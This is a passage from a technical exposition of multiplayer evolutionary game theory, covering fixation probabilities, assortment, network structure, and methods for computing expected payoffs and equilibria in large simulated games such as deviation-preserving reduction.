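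The rest points of nonlinear games also move in a finite population. If ten neighbours take turns clearing the fallen tree in random groups of three, helping and staying at home earn the same when three or seven of them help, which is 30% or 70%. In an infinite population, the two earn the same when 21% or 79% help.

### Which strategy takes over

Chance also affects which strategy survives in a finite population. At each step of the Moran process, one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the population, even if the replicator equation predicts a stable mixture. The fixation probability is the chance that a single mutant's descendants take over. In a population of N individuals, this probability is 1/N if all strategies have the same fitness, and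 researchers say that selection favours a mutant if its fixation probability is higher than that.

Wu and colleagues set fitness equal to $e^{s\pi}$, where s is the intensity of selection. Let $g_j$ be the payoff advantage of A over B when j individuals use A. The fixation probability of a single A player is then

$$\rho_A=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\exp\left(-s\sum_{j=1}^{l}g_j\right)}\approx\frac1N+\frac{s}{N^2}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}(N-j)\,g_j .$$

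The approximation holds under weak selection, when the game has a small effect on fitness. The advantage $g_j$ has more weight when A is rare, because every mutant line starts out rare and most never become much more common.

In a large population, the sum becomes an integral of $(1-x)g(x)$. Each term of the binomial average for g then contributes $(n-k)d_k$, up to a common factor, where $d_k$ is the gain from switching. Selection therefore favours a single A player if

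$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(n-k)\,d_k>0 .$$

A single A player also has a better chance of taking over from B than a single B player has of taking over from A if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}d_k>0 .$$

Kurokawa and Ihara published these conditions for large populations in 2009. Gokhale and Traulsen found the exact conditions for any N and showed that, in their process, the comparison between A and B holds for any intensity of selection.

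With two players, the first condition is $2d_0+d_1>0$, which means that A earns more than B when a third of the population uses A. This is the one-third law. In a game where each strategy is the best reply to itself, selection favours a single A player if the unstable rest point is below one third.

The law depends on the payoff difference being linear in x. The integral is a weighted average of g(x) in which the average value of x is one third. This equals g(1/3) if g is linear, but generally not if it is curved. Two games with three players show the effect:

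| Gains from switching to A ($d_0, d_1, d_2$) | Fixation condition | Unstable rest point |
|---|---|---|
| −1, −1, 5 | Exactly balanced | 41% |
| −1, 1, 1 | Exactly balanced | 29% |

In both games, a single A player has the same chance of taking over as it would without selection, although the rest points are on opposite sides of one third. Replacing one third with another fixed fraction would not make the law hold for every game, because the critical position of the rest point depends on the shape of the gain function.

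The fallen-tree example, with gains of −1, 2 and −1, is also exactly balanced, because 3(−1) + 2(2) + 1(−1) = 0. If helping costs 1.1 instead of 1, selection opposes a single helper, even though helpers earn more than non-helpers when a third of the population helps.

Selection can favour a single mutant of either type in the same game. Gokhale and Traulsen write that this is impossible in two-player games, but the Hawk-Dove game used earlier is a counterexample. Each type's gain is 1 against the other type and −1 against its own, and 2(1) − 1 is positive. Each type does well when rare, so a single mutant of either type has a better than neutral chance of taking over.

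*Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* shows that results for weak selection need not hold when selection is stronger. If the cost of helping is 0.9, weak selection favours a single helper in a large population. Under strong selection the helper almost certainly disappears, because helping is advantageous only once helpers are common enough. Wu and colleagues proved that as selection becomes more intense, the fixation probability either rises throughout, falls throughout, or rises to a single peak and then falls. A strategy that is certain to take over under very strong selection is therefore at least as likely to take over as a neutral strategy at every lower intensity.

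Population size also affects what counts as weak selection. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* assumes that the product of selection intensity and population size approaches zero, and notes that assuming a different relation between the two can change the conditions for cooperation.

A strategy's advantage can even slow its takeover. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, A always does at least as well as B, but its lead shrinks as it spreads. Under weak selection, when A does take over, it needs more time on average than a neutral mutant would. The delay is longer in games with more players.

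### Few games per lifetime

Hauert and Miękisz note in *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (2018) that the number of games each individual plays has no effect on the replicator equation in an infinite population, because chance differences in payoff average out over the users of each strategy. This conclusion requires fitness to be linear in payoff.

Suppose instead that fitness is a function f of an individual's average payoff per game. With a single game per lifetime, the average fitness of strategy i is

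$$F_i=\sum_k P(k)\,f\big(a_i(k)\big),$$

where P(k) is the probability of the co-player composition k. With very many games, it is $f(\pi_i)$. The two are equal at every population state if f is a straight line, but generally not if it is curved.

In the fallen tree example, suppose half the population helps and fitness is $e^{\pi}$. A helper earns 2 with probability 3/4 and −1 with probability 1/4. A neighbour who stays at home earns 3 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise.

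| Games per lifetime | Average fitness of helpers | Average fitness of those who stay at home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.63 | 5.77 |
| 2 | 4.80 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.78 | 2.31 |
| Very many | 3.49 | 2.12 |

With a single game, staying at home has higher fitness than helping, despite its lower expected payoff. The payoffs of the two strategies have the same variance, but the rare result is a large win for players who stay at home and a loss for helpers, and the exponential function gives large wins extra weight. With two or more games, good and bad results average out enough that helping has the higher fitness.

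Under weak selection, $e^{s\pi}$ is close to the linear function $1+s\pi$, so the number of games matters much less. The expected-payoff formula is therefore more reliable for games with a small effect on fitness than for games that decide whether an individual survives.

### Playing against one's competitors

The usual derivation of the replicator equation from imitation also assumes that the two people who compare payoffs have not just played each other. If they always have, part of each payoff comes from their own encounter. Hauert and Miękisz worked out the effect for pairs. When each individual plays h games, one of them against the competitor, an i player competing with a j player earns on average

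$$\frac{(h-1)\,\pi_i+u_{ij}}{h},$$

where $u_{ij}$ is the payoff to i against j. In the Hawk-Dove game, the usual assumption leads to 50% Hawks. With four games per individual, the new formula gives 83%, because a Hawk gains from its encounter with the Dove it competes against. With three games or fewer, Hawks take over completely. If the only game is the one between the competitors, the strategy that earns more in a mixed pair always spreads, however badly its users do against each other.

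The same reasoning applies to the linear public goods game. When a contributor and a free rider are in the same group, the contributor earns c less than the free rider. In the other h − 1 games, they have separate random co-players, and the contributor's average advantage is $c(r/n-1)$. Contributing therefore spreads if

$$r>\frac{nh}{h-1}.$$

For groups of five and four games per person, the threshold is 6.67. It approaches 5 as the number of games increases.

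Competition within small groups can matter even in an infinite population. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes a model by Hilbe in which individuals both play and reproduce within random groups of fixed size. This model leads to the replicator equation with a slightly modified payoff matrix and reproduces finite-population results such as the one-third law.

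Hauert and Miękisz also simulated populations of 100 in which people almost always copied whoever had earned more. Each person had four partners and hunted either stags or hares. Hunting stags earned 1 if the partner also hunted stags and nothing otherwise, while hunting hares earned a whatever the partner did. When people compared earnings with someone who was not necessarily a partner, the population mostly hunted stags if a was below 1/2. When they compared earnings only with partners, the population mostly hunted stags only if a was below 1/4, and it spent about as much time hunting hares as stags if a was between 1/4 and 1/2.

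### Groups of different sizes

If group size varies, the expected payoff is an average over sizes:

$$\pi_i(x)=\sum_n q_n\,\pi_i^{(n)}(x).$$

Here $q_n$ is the probability that a focal player is in a group of size n, and $\pi_i^{(n)}$ is her expected payoff in such a group. In the linear public goods game with a fixed r, a contributor gets back r/n of her payment, so contributing spreads if

$$r>\frac{1}{\sum_n q_n/n}.$$

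If a player is equally likely to be in a group of two or a group of eight, the average of 1/n is 0.3125 and the threshold is 3.2, whereas using the mean group size would give a threshold of 5. Small groups lower the threshold a lot because a contributor in a pair gets back half of what her contribution produces.

The probability of each group size must be the fraction of players in groups of that size, not the fraction of groups. If half of the groups have two members and half have eight, then 80% of players are in groups of eight, and the threshold rises to 5. With this kind of variation, the threshold always equals the mean group size, because larger groups contain proportionally more players.

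In other games, the effect of variation depends on the gains from switching. Peña and Nöldeke (2016) found that more variation in the sizes players experience promotes cooperation if the sequence of gains is convex, meaning that each step between gains is at least as large as the one before, and inhibits it if the sequence is concave. The reason is simplest when the gains don't depend directly on group size. As shown earlier, an extra co-player then changes the average gain by x times an average of the steps between gains. The difference between two successive changes is $x^2$ times an average of the differences between consecutive steps. If the sequence is convex, those differences are never negative, so the gain function is convex in n and its average over different sizes is at least its value at the mean size.

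In the volunteer's dilemma, the gain from volunteering is b − c if no one else in the group volunteers and −c if one or more others do, so the gains form a convex sequence. With c/b = 0.25, the stable share of volunteers is 29% in groups of five. If players are equally likely to be in a group of two or a group of eight, the mean size is still five, but the stable share is 51%.

Variation in group size can also make otherwise equivalent payoff rules have different effects. *Consequences of fluctuating group size for the evolution of cooperation* (2010) compares two ways of combining a benefit from the group's total effort with a cost of one's own effort. One rule adds the two factors, and the other multiplies them. The rules lead to equivalent dynamics when all groups are the same size, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, but not when sizes vary.

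Variation in group size can also create a mixture of strategies that neither size would support alone. Kontorovsky, Pinasco and Vazquez (2021), in *Random multi-player games*, combine duels with "truels", or three-player shoot-outs. Perfect players always hit their target, and mediocre players hit half the time. The payoff is the chance of being the last survivor. Perfect players take over a population that fights only duels, but mediocre players take over one that fights only truels, because perfect players aim at each other first and a mediocre player can fire into the air while they do.

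Let p be the chance that a focal player's next fight is a duel, and let x be the share of perfect players. The survival probabilities that Kontorovsky and colleagues calculate give a payoff difference of

$$\pi_{\text{perfect}}-\pi_{\text{mediocre}}=\frac{p}{4}-\frac{(1-p)(1+3x)}{24}.$$

A stable mixture of perfect and imperfect players exists if p, the probability that a player's fight is a duel rather than a truel, is between 1/7 and 2/5. At p = 1/4, a third of the players are perfect. If instead a quarter of all fights were duels, p would be only 2/11, because a duel has two players and a truel has three. The share of perfect players would then be 11%.

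### Co-players who resemble the focal player

Assortment means that individuals meet others of their own type more often than they would under random grouping. In the simplest model, each co-player copies the focal player's strategy with probability $\alpha$ and is otherwise drawn at random from the population. If a share $x$ of the population contributes, a co-player contributes with probability $\alpha+(1-\alpha)x$ when the focal player contributes and $(1-\alpha)x$ when she free rides.

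A contributor therefore has, on average, (n − 1)α more contributing co-players than a free rider. In the linear public goods game, contributing spreads if

$$r>\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\alpha}.$$

With groups of five and α = 0.25, the threshold is 2.5. As groups grow, it approaches 1/α instead of increasing without limit, so at α = 0.25 a multiplier of 4 is enough for groups of any size. Setting α to −1/(N − 1) gives the threshold for a finite population. Drawing without replacement is therefore a slight negative assortment, in which players meet their own type less often than its share of the population.

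Biologists usually explain assortment by kinship. If α is the chance that a co-player has inherited the same strategy from a common ancestor, it measures relatedness. The threshold is then a case of Hamilton's rule, under which helping spreads if relatedness times the benefit to others exceeds the cost to the helper:

$$\alpha\,\frac{(n-1)rc}{n}>c-\frac{rc}{n}.$$

The left side contains what the other n − 1 members receive from one contribution. The right side is the contributor's cost minus her own share of the return.

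For nonlinear games, a single value of α is not enough, because it also matters whether the copies are in the same groups. Suppose α is the same in two versions of the fallen tree. In the first, each co-player is a copy independently of the other. In the second, either both co-players are copies, as in a family group, or neither is.

| α | Rest points with independent copies | Rest points with family groups |
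|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% and 79% | 21% and 79% |
| 0.10 | 10% and 90% | 15% and 85% |
| 0.25 | None; helping takes over | 6% and 94% |

A rare helper needs only one other helper, so a second copy among her co-players adds no benefit. Spreading the same number of copies over more groups gives more helpers the partner they need. If a project requires all three members, concentrating copies in fewer groups works better, because a rare participant succeeds only if both co-players are copies. With α = 0.25, this happens 6% of the time with independent copies and 25% of the time in family groups.

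Models of relatives therefore replace α with the probability of each possible family structure. For three players, we need the chance that all three share an ancestor, the chance that only the focal player and one co-player do, and the chance that only the two co-players do. The expected payoff is an average over these cases, with one draw from the population for each family in the group. Larger groups have more cases, but in linear games only the average relatedness matters.

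In *Altruism Can Proliferate through Population Viscosity despite High Random Gene Flow*, altruists behave like the reciprocators in the repeated public goods game described earlier. They need less relatedness to spread when the game lasts more rounds.

### Games on graphs

When individuals stay near their relatives or copy their neighbours, assortment develops without anyone choosing partners. But local reproduction also makes neighbours compete, which can cancel the benefit of assortment. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, therefore stress that a model without random mixing must specify both how groups form and who imitates whom.

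Wang and colleagues derived replicator equations for any number of strategies on a regular graph, a network in which every individual has the same number of neighbours. They assume an infinite population, weak selection, and a network without triangles, meaning that no two neighbours of an individual are neighbours of each other.

With n − 1 neighbours, each individual takes part in n games. Under pairwise comparison, she looks at a random neighbour and copies the neighbour's strategy with a probability that depends on the difference between their payoffs. Since selection is weak, most changes of strategy are neutral copying, and the clustering settles down long before the overall shares change much. A neighbour of an individual then uses strategy j with a probability that depends only on the individual's own strategy and on $x_j$. It is the same as if the neighbour were a copy of her with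 probability

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{n-2}$$

and a random member of the population otherwise. This step, called the pair approximation, provides the probabilities needed to average the payoffs over all compositions in each game. The result is an equation of the form

$$\dot x_i\propto x_i\left(\pi_i^{(0)}-\pi_i^{(1)}\right),$$

where $\pi_i^{(0)}$ is the average total payoff of individuals who use i, and $\pi_i^{(1)}$ is that of their neighbours. To write down the equation for a game with m strategies, a researcher has to calculate at most m(2m − 1) average payoffs, or 15 for three strategies.

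In the linear public goods game, contributing spreads on these graphs if r is above n, exactly as in a well-mixed population. With four neighbours, α is 1/3. If contributors competed with the whole population, this clustering would lower the threshold from 5 to about 2.8. But they compete with their neighbours, who share in the same pots, and this raises the threshold back to 5.

The structure does make a difference once some contributors punish free riders. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, players interact in groups of five, a contribution costs 1, and contributions are multiplied by 3. Under peer punishment, each punisher pays 0.7 for every free rider in her group. In a well-mixed population, free riders survive from some starting points however large the fine is. On the graph, their formula implies that free riding disappears from every mixed starting point if the fine is above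 about 4.6. Under pool punishment, where a punisher pays a single fee of 0.7, a fine above 2.75 leads to a cycle in which punishers replace free riders, ordinary contributors replace punishers, and free riders replace ordinary contributors. Small fines work less well on the graph than in a well-mixed population. Earlier simulations with stronger selection produced the same kinds of outcome, but the exact boundaries differed.

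The updating rule matters as much as the network. Under death-birth updating, a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant place. Hauert and Miękisz point out that these competitors tend not to play each other, so contributors give less help to their rivals. Whether a network helps cooperation also depends on the baseline. On a square lattice with pairwise-comparison updating, Hauert and Miękisz found fewer cooperators in a costly version of Hawk-Dove than the ordinary replicator equation predicts, but more than in a well-mixed population where competitors also play each other.

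Groups also connect people who are not neighbours, since two neighbours of the same organiser play in her game. Perc and colleagues report that, as a result, cooperation in simulated public goods games does best with almost no random error in copying on every lattice they compare. In pairwise games, the best amount of error for cooperation depends on whether the lattice contains overlapping triangles.

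Wang and Su (2026), in *Public goods games on any population structure*, extend the theory to finite networks of any shape, with or without triangles. Each individual's payoff is the average over her games. They calculate the average time since two individuals' strategies came from a common source, and use these times to find the multiplier at which weak selection begins to favour a single contributor.

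A star, with one hub and many leaves, has a threshold of 4. The argument is simplest under death-birth updating, where only the leaves compete. Each leaf plays a two-player game with the hub and also plays in the hub's large game. In her own game, a contributing leaf gains r/2 − 1 compared with a free-riding leaf. In the hub's game they share the same pot, so she earns 1 less. Her total advantage is r/2 − 2, which is positive if r is above 4. The earlier formula nh/(h − 1) also gives 4 when each person plays two games, shares one of them with the competitor, and plays the other in a group of two. The star's threshold does not increase with the number of leaves, whereas on regular graphs larger groups need a larger multiplier.

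Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks with three to eight members. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold was 30 or lower on 98.6% of them. Only fully connected networks never supported contributing. In these networks every group contains the whole population, which is the case n = N in the formula for finite populations. On larger random networks, having more neighbours made cooperation harder, while triangles made it easier, mainly under death-birth updating.

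In these models, an individual's neighbours determine her groups. Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, instead start from the groups themselves, as with people who belong to several clubs. Everybody belongs to G groups of n. Under death-birth updating in a large population, selection favours contributing in the linear public goods game if

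$$r>\frac{nG}{G+1}$$

for groups of two or three. With three people per group and two groups per person, the threshold is 2 instead of 3. It rises towards 3 as people join more groups, because a contributor's other groups then contain proportionally fewer of her own type. In simulations with 95 individuals, the fixation probabilities agreed with the theory.

With a synergy factor w, Sheng and colleagues find a single threshold for three-player groups. When people belong to very many groups, it is

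$$r>\frac{18}{w^2+2w+3}.$$

For w = 1.2, this is about 2.63, within the range from 2.08 to 3 where the outcome of the replicator equation depends on the starting state. The fixation condition divides this range according to whether a single contributor has a better than neutral chance of fixation.

For general three-player games, their condition approaches the rule $3d_0+2d_1+d_2>0$ as the number of groups per person increases. In the fallen tree game, this sum is exactly zero, but under the full condition selection favours a single helper for any finite number of groups per person above one. Even a little clustering favours the helper, because it makes her more likely to find the one partner she needs when helpers are rare.

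## Computing the expected payoffs in practice

The expected payoff is a finite sum, so a computer can evaluate it exactly if the payoff table fits in memory. In large games the sum has many terms, and in complex games the payoffs must first be estimated.

### The size of the table

The savings from using a count payoff table grow quickly with the size of the game.

| Players | Strategies | Entries in the full list | Rows in the count table | Co-player compositions |
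|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 28 | 21 |
| 15 | 15 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 77,558,760 | 40,116,600 |
| 100 | 3 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 5,151 | 5,050 |
| 100 | 6 | 7 × 10⁷⁷ | 96,560,646 | 91,962,520 |

Symmetry helps most when the game has few strategies or few players. Doubling the number of players from 100 to 200 makes the count table about four times as long with three strategies, but about 30 times as long with six. *Scaling Simulation-Based Game Analysis through Deviation-Preserving Reduction* (Wiedenbeck and Wellman, 2012) illustrates the limits of symmetry with a game of 15 players and 15 strategies. If simulating each row took one second, filling in the table would take more than two years.

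Wiedenbeck and Brinkman store one row for each co-player composition instead of one for each group profile. For the auction with three bidders, the count table has room for 30 payoffs, but 12 of these places are empty because nobody in the group uses the strategy. The new table has six rows of three payoffs, none of them empty. In a game with 100 players, the new table has only 2% fewer rows if there are three strategies and 5% fewer if there are six. It mainly saves time, because the probability of a co-player composition doesn't depend on the focal player's strategy, so the program can calculate it once and use it for every strategy.

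With 100 players and six strategies, the new table holds about 552 million payoffs. At four bytes each, they take up about 2.2 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can store.

### The algorithm

A search for equilibria with the replicator equation has these steps:

1. List all the co-player compositions.
2. For each composition, calculate the multinomial coefficient. Multiply the payoffs in its row by this number and store the results.
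3. Choose a starting state x.
4. For each composition, calculate the product of shares $x_1^{k_1}\cdots x_m^{k_m}$.
5. Multiply the stored payoffs by these products and add up the results for each strategy. The sums are the expected payoffs $\pi_i$.
6. Update the shares. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman multiply each share by $\pi_i/\bar\pi$.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until the shares stop changing or the program reaches a set number of rounds.
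8. Calculate the regret, $\max_i \pi_i-\bar\pi$, which is the most that one player could gain by switching. Keep the state if its regret is close to zero.
9. Start again from other states.

The first two steps don't depend on the shares, so the program does them only once. Step 6 requires nonnegative payoffs, but we can add the same constant K to every payoff without changing the equilibria. The update is then the growth rule described earlier, with a step length of 1/K, so a larger K makes the search slower but smoother.

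For the neighbours with the fallen tree, adding 1 to each payoff is enough. Two, one and no other helpers can arise in one, two and one orders. Multiplying the payoffs by these counts gives stored payoffs of 3, 6 and 0 for helping and 4, 2 and 1 for staying at home. If half the population helps, each product of shares is 0.25, so helping earns 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, staying at home earns 0.25 × 7 = 1.75, and the mean is 2. The regret is 0.25, and the share of helpers rises to 0.5 × 2.25/2 = 56%. Further rounds bring it to the stable equilibrium at 79%, where the regret is zero.

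The regret test is necessary because a rest point need not be an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a population of only cooperators is a rest point but not an equilibrium. The search can also cycle without converging, as in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

### Large numbers and logarithms

Multinomial coefficients soon become too large for standard 64-bit integers, which can't exceed about 9.2 × 10¹⁸. With five strategies, some coefficients pass this limit once the game has 33 players.

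The products of shares become extremely small at the same time. Suppose that a focal player has 99 co-players and three strategies are equally common. There are about 1.43 × 10⁴⁵ ways to assign the co-players evenly to the strategies, each with a probability of about 5.82 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The probability of an even split is the product of these two numbers, about 0.0083, but both factors are outside the range of the 32-bit numbers that Wiedenbeck and Brinkman use on graphics processors.

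Adding logarithms avoids the problem. The natural logarithms of the two factors, 103.97 and −108.76, sum to −4.79, and $e^{-4.79}\approx 0.0083$. If all payoffs are positive, the program can multiply each coefficient by its payoff and store the logarithm of the product. When Wiedenbeck and Brinkman tested this method on random games with up to 512 players, the errors were at least seven orders of magnitude smaller than the range of payoffs in the game.

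These changes, together with a graphics processor that handles many terms at once, made the search for equilibria roughly ten thousand times faster than it was with an earlier program. In tests with four strategies, the new program calculated expected payoffs for 384 players in less time than the simplest version needed for 12.

### Which equilibria a search finds

Replicator dynamics and gradient descent, another search method, often find different equilibria. Gradient descent changes the shares in whichever direction most reduces the sum of the possible gains,

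$$\sum_i \max(0,\ \pi_i-\bar\pi),$$

which is zero at every equilibrium, stable or unstable. In the fallen-tree game, a replicator search can find the equilibria at 0% and 79%, but it moves away from the unstable one at 21% unless it starts exactly there. Gradient descent with small steps reaches 21% from any start between about 10% and 43%. An equilibrium that gradient descent finds is therefore not necessarily one that an evolving population would approach.

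Gradient descent can also stop at a state that is not an equilibrium. If the cost of helping is 1.6, the only equilibrium is that nobody helps. But if more than about 18% of the population helps at the start, gradient descent stops at 48%, because a small move in either direction would increase the possible gains. The regret there is 0.05, so the test in step 8 rejects this state only if its threshold is lower.

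Wiedenbeck and Brinkman used replicator dynamics and gradient descent to search for approximate equilibria in a game with 100 players and three strategies. Both methods found three of the equilibria, replicator dynamics alone found two more, and gradient descent alone found another six. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman recommend running both methods from many starting points, often as many as 100. Gradient descent takes about ten times as long, because it also requires computing how each expected payoff changes with each strategy's share.

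Neither method is certain to find every equilibrium, and both become less reliable with many strategies. One remedy is to look for equilibria that use only a few of them. With 20 players and ten strategies, the count table has about 10 million rows. Finding and checking an equilibrium that mixes two particular strategies requires only 181 of them, 21 for groups that use only these two and 160 for groups in which one player uses one of the other eight. If a player could gain by switching to one of the eight, the search adds that strategy and runs again.

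Free software can do these calculations. Wiedenbeck and Brinkman describe two libraries, one in Julia for symmetric games and one in Python for games with several roles, such as buyers and sellers. EGTtools, another Python library, has a function for the replicator equation with n players. It takes the current shares, the group size and a payoff table with a row for each strategy and a column for each group composition, and returns the rate of change of each share. A simple way to test any such program is to run the Hawk-Dove game used earlier. A result of 77% Hawks instead of 50% would suggest that the program uses the group-based formula.

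### Payoffs from simulation

Many games are too complex for researchers to write down the payoffs directly. For example, a trading strategy may be a long computer program whose profit depends on thousands of orders from other programs. In empirical game-theoretic analysis, researchers instead choose a few strategies, simulate each group profile many times and enter the average payoffs in the table.

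The simulations can require a lot of computation. Wellman and colleagues report that in a competition for programs that managed computer factories, a single run took seven hours of processor time, and the results varied greatly with customer demand. They estimated how demand affected profits and corrected each result for unusually high or low demand, which reduced the number of runs they needed by up to half.

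If the game is too large for a payoff table, a program can learn the expected payoffs from a sample. Sokota, Ho and Wiedenbeck (2019), in *Learning Deviation Payoffs in Simulation-Based Games*, choose many population states at random, draw a group from each and simulate its game. They train a neural network to predict each strategy's expected payoff from the population state, and use the predictions to search for equilibria. They then simulate more games near the equilibria they find and retrain the network. In a game with 100 players and three strategies, the predictions closely matched the true values.

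As printed, the training rule of Sokota and colleagues may introduce an error. They draw whole groups, so they need to count a strategy's payoff once for each player using it. The rule instead counts it once for each group in which the strategy appears, so the network would learn the group-based average. With 100 players, the two averages usually differ little relative to the full range of payoffs. But a small difference can reverse the ranking of two strategies, as in the earlier public goods game with ten players. Drawing only the co-players at random would avoid the problem.

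A simulated table also covers only the strategies the researchers chose. Wellman and colleagues give an example in which researchers add four strategies one at a time. The equilibria among the first one, two and three strategies have regrets of 3, 4 and 5 respectively in the full game, so adding strategies makes the result worse until the table includes the fourth.

### How errors in the table affect the equilibria

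*A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* proves that if every payoff in an estimated table is within ε of its true value, any equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the true game. In a 2ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than 2ε by switching strategies.

To prove this for a symmetric game, let $\hat\pi_i$ and $\hat{\bar\pi}$ be the expected and mean payoffs calculated from the estimated table. Each expected payoff is an average of entries in the table, with the same weights in both games. Since no entry is wrong by more than ε, no average of them is either, so

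$$|\hat\pi_i(x)-\pi_i(x)|\le\varepsilon,\qquad |\hat{\bar\pi}(x)-\bar\pi(x)|\le\varepsilon .$$

If x is an equilibrium of the estimated game, then $\hat\pi_i(x)\le\hat{\bar\pi}(x)$ for every strategy i. Therefore

$$\pi_i(x)\le\hat\pi_i(x)+\varepsilon\le\hat{\bar\pi}(x)+\varepsilon\le\bar\pi(x)+2\varepsilon .$$

A player who switches to strategy i can therefore gain at most 2ε.

The same reasoning works in the other direction, so every equilibrium of the true game has a regret of at most 2ε in the estimated game. Researchers can therefore include all the true equilibria by keeping every state whose estimated regret is at most 2ε. Some of these states will not be true equilibria, but none has a true regret above 4ε.

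The lemma does not determine where a population will go. Suppose that helping to clear the tree costs 1.6, so helping dies out from any mixed start. An estimated table makes every payoff to helping 0.06 too high and every payoff to staying at home 0.06 too low. In the estimated game, helping costs 1.48, and there is a stable equilibrium where 56% of the population helps. By the lemma, nobody in the true game could gain more than 0.12 by switching at that state, and the actual gain from staying at home is 0.07. But in the true game, a population that starts there moves away until nobody helps.

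If each estimated expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, the estimated rate of change of $x_i$ at each state is wrong by at most $2\varepsilon x_i$, so the true and estimated paths stay close for a while. Over a longer time, a tiny error can change the outcome. In Rock-Paper-Scissors with equal gains and losses, for example, slightly misestimating the payoff for winning turns the closed loops into spirals.

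### How many simulations are enough?

By Hoeffding's inequality, if payoffs lie in a range of width c, the average of s independent simulations differs from the expected payoff by ε or more with probability at most $2e^{-2s\varepsilon^2/c^2}$. Halving ε therefore requires four times as many simulations to keep the same bound.

*A Generalised Method* applies this bound to a simplified form of poker with two players and three strategies each, where payoffs range from −13 to 13. To be 95% sure that all 18 payoffs in the table are within 0.05 of the truth, researchers would need about 886,000 simulations for each pair of strategies, compared with the 100 they had run. The number of simulations needed per row grows slowly with the size of the table. With 100 players and three strategies there are 15,150 payoffs, but at the same range and accuracy each row would need only about twice as many simulations.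 The total number of simulations would still be far higher because the table has many more rows.

These bounds allow for the worst case, and the actual errors are often much smaller. Wellman and colleagues simulated an auction with two bidders and two strategies only 20 times per profile. A bound that accounts for the variation in payoffs guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the errors are below about 5.63. Yet the equilibrium they calculated had a true regret of 0.01.

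They also estimated the regret from the data alone, by bootstrapping. From the 20 results for each profile, they repeatedly drew 20 at random, allowing repeats, and built a new table from each set of draws. The equilibrium had an average regret of 0.24 in these tables, and 95% of the values were below 0.72. This overestimated the true regret here, but by much less than the bound did. However, bootstrapping doesn't provide a guarantee, and it can't detect a mistake in the simulator.

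### Replacing a large game with a small one

Player reduction also saves simulations, by approximating the full game with a game that has fewer players. The reduced game takes its payoffs from selected rows of the full game's payoff table, so only those rows need to be simulated. Three methods differ in how many of the original players each player in the reduced game represents. The table shows them for a full game with 25 players. Its last column gives the multiplier above which contributing spreads in the linear public goods game.

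| Game | Players | The focal player represents | Each co-player represents | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full game | 25 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| Hierarchical reduction | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Deviation-preserving reduction | 5 | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| Twins reduction | 2 | 1 | 24 | 25 |

*Approximate Strategic Reasoning Through Hierarchical Reduction of Large Symmetric Games* introduced the first method in 2005. The method's weakness is that players can change strategy only in blocks. When five contributors act together, each gets back five times as much as she would from her own contribution alone. Contributing therefore spreads in the small game at any multiplier above 5, but a single player in the full game loses by contributing unless the multiplier is above 25.

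Wiedenbeck and Wellman designed deviation-preserving reduction to correct this. The focal player decides only for herself, while each of her four co-players represents six people. For example, if two co-players use A and two use B, she earns the payoff she would get in the full game against 12 A players and 12 B players. Everyone using the same strategy is an equilibrium of the small game exactly when it is an equilibrium of the full game. Twins reduction, the bloc shortcut used earlier for the auction, also has this property, but it assumes that all of the focal player's co-players use the same strategy.

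The reduction can save much work. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Validate Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2016) studies a market with one market maker, who always offers to buy and sell, and 25 other traders, who choose among ten strategies. A full table for the traders would have more than 52 million rows. Reducing the 25 traders to five leaves 7,150 profiles to simulate.

All these methods assume that payoffs change smoothly with the number of people using each strategy. Threshold games can badly violate this assumption. Suppose that a group of 25 needs ten contributors. A focal player is pivotal if exactly nine of her 24 co-players contribute, which happens with a probability of up to 17%, depending on the population state. In the deviation-preserving reduction, the number of contributing co-players is always a multiple of six, so she is never pivotal and never gains by contributing.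 If the threshold is seven instead, she is pivotal when exactly six co-players contribute. This has a probability of at most 19% in the full game but up to 42% in the reduced game. If contributing costs 30% of the benefit, it would therefore persist in the reduced game but die out in the full one.

Wiedenbeck and Wellman tested the methods on random games small enough to solve in full and found that deviation-preserving reduction gave better approximate equilibria than the other two. Wellman and colleagues cite work from 2018 that used it for financial markets with up to 216 traders, where the regret due to the reduction was small compared with the random variation in the results. For a new game, researchers can check an equilibrium of the small game by drawing co-players from it and simulating the full game. This shows whether a player would gain by switching strategies, but it can't reveal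 equilibria that the small game lacks.

### Trading strategies and trained agents

The examples that follow date from before 2025, so they are history as far as the abilities of the agents are concerned.

Many early studies dealt with the continuous double auction, a market in which buyers and sellers can make offers at any time. The size of the table limited how many strategies they could compare. In the first such study, by Walsh and colleagues, a fourth strategy would have added 1,540 rows to the table's 231. A later study compared 14 strategies for 16 traders by reducing the game to four players, which cut the number of rows from 68 million to 2,380.

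Researchers also used estimated games to test changes in the rules of a market. In the competition between computer manufacturers, the programs bought far more parts than they needed early in the game. The organisers could raise the cost of storage, so Vorobeychik and colleagues estimated a game for each of several storage costs and compared the equilibria. Higher costs reduced these early purchases, but no reasonable cost solved the problem.

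Reinforcement learning later made it possible to add strategies automatically. In policy-space response oracles, a method Lanctot and colleagues published in 2017, a program finds an equilibrium of the current table and trains a new agent to do as well as possible against it. It then adds the agent to the table and repeats. If training can't produce an agent that earns more than the equilibrium payoff, this is evidence that no strategy outside the table does, but a better training method might still find one.

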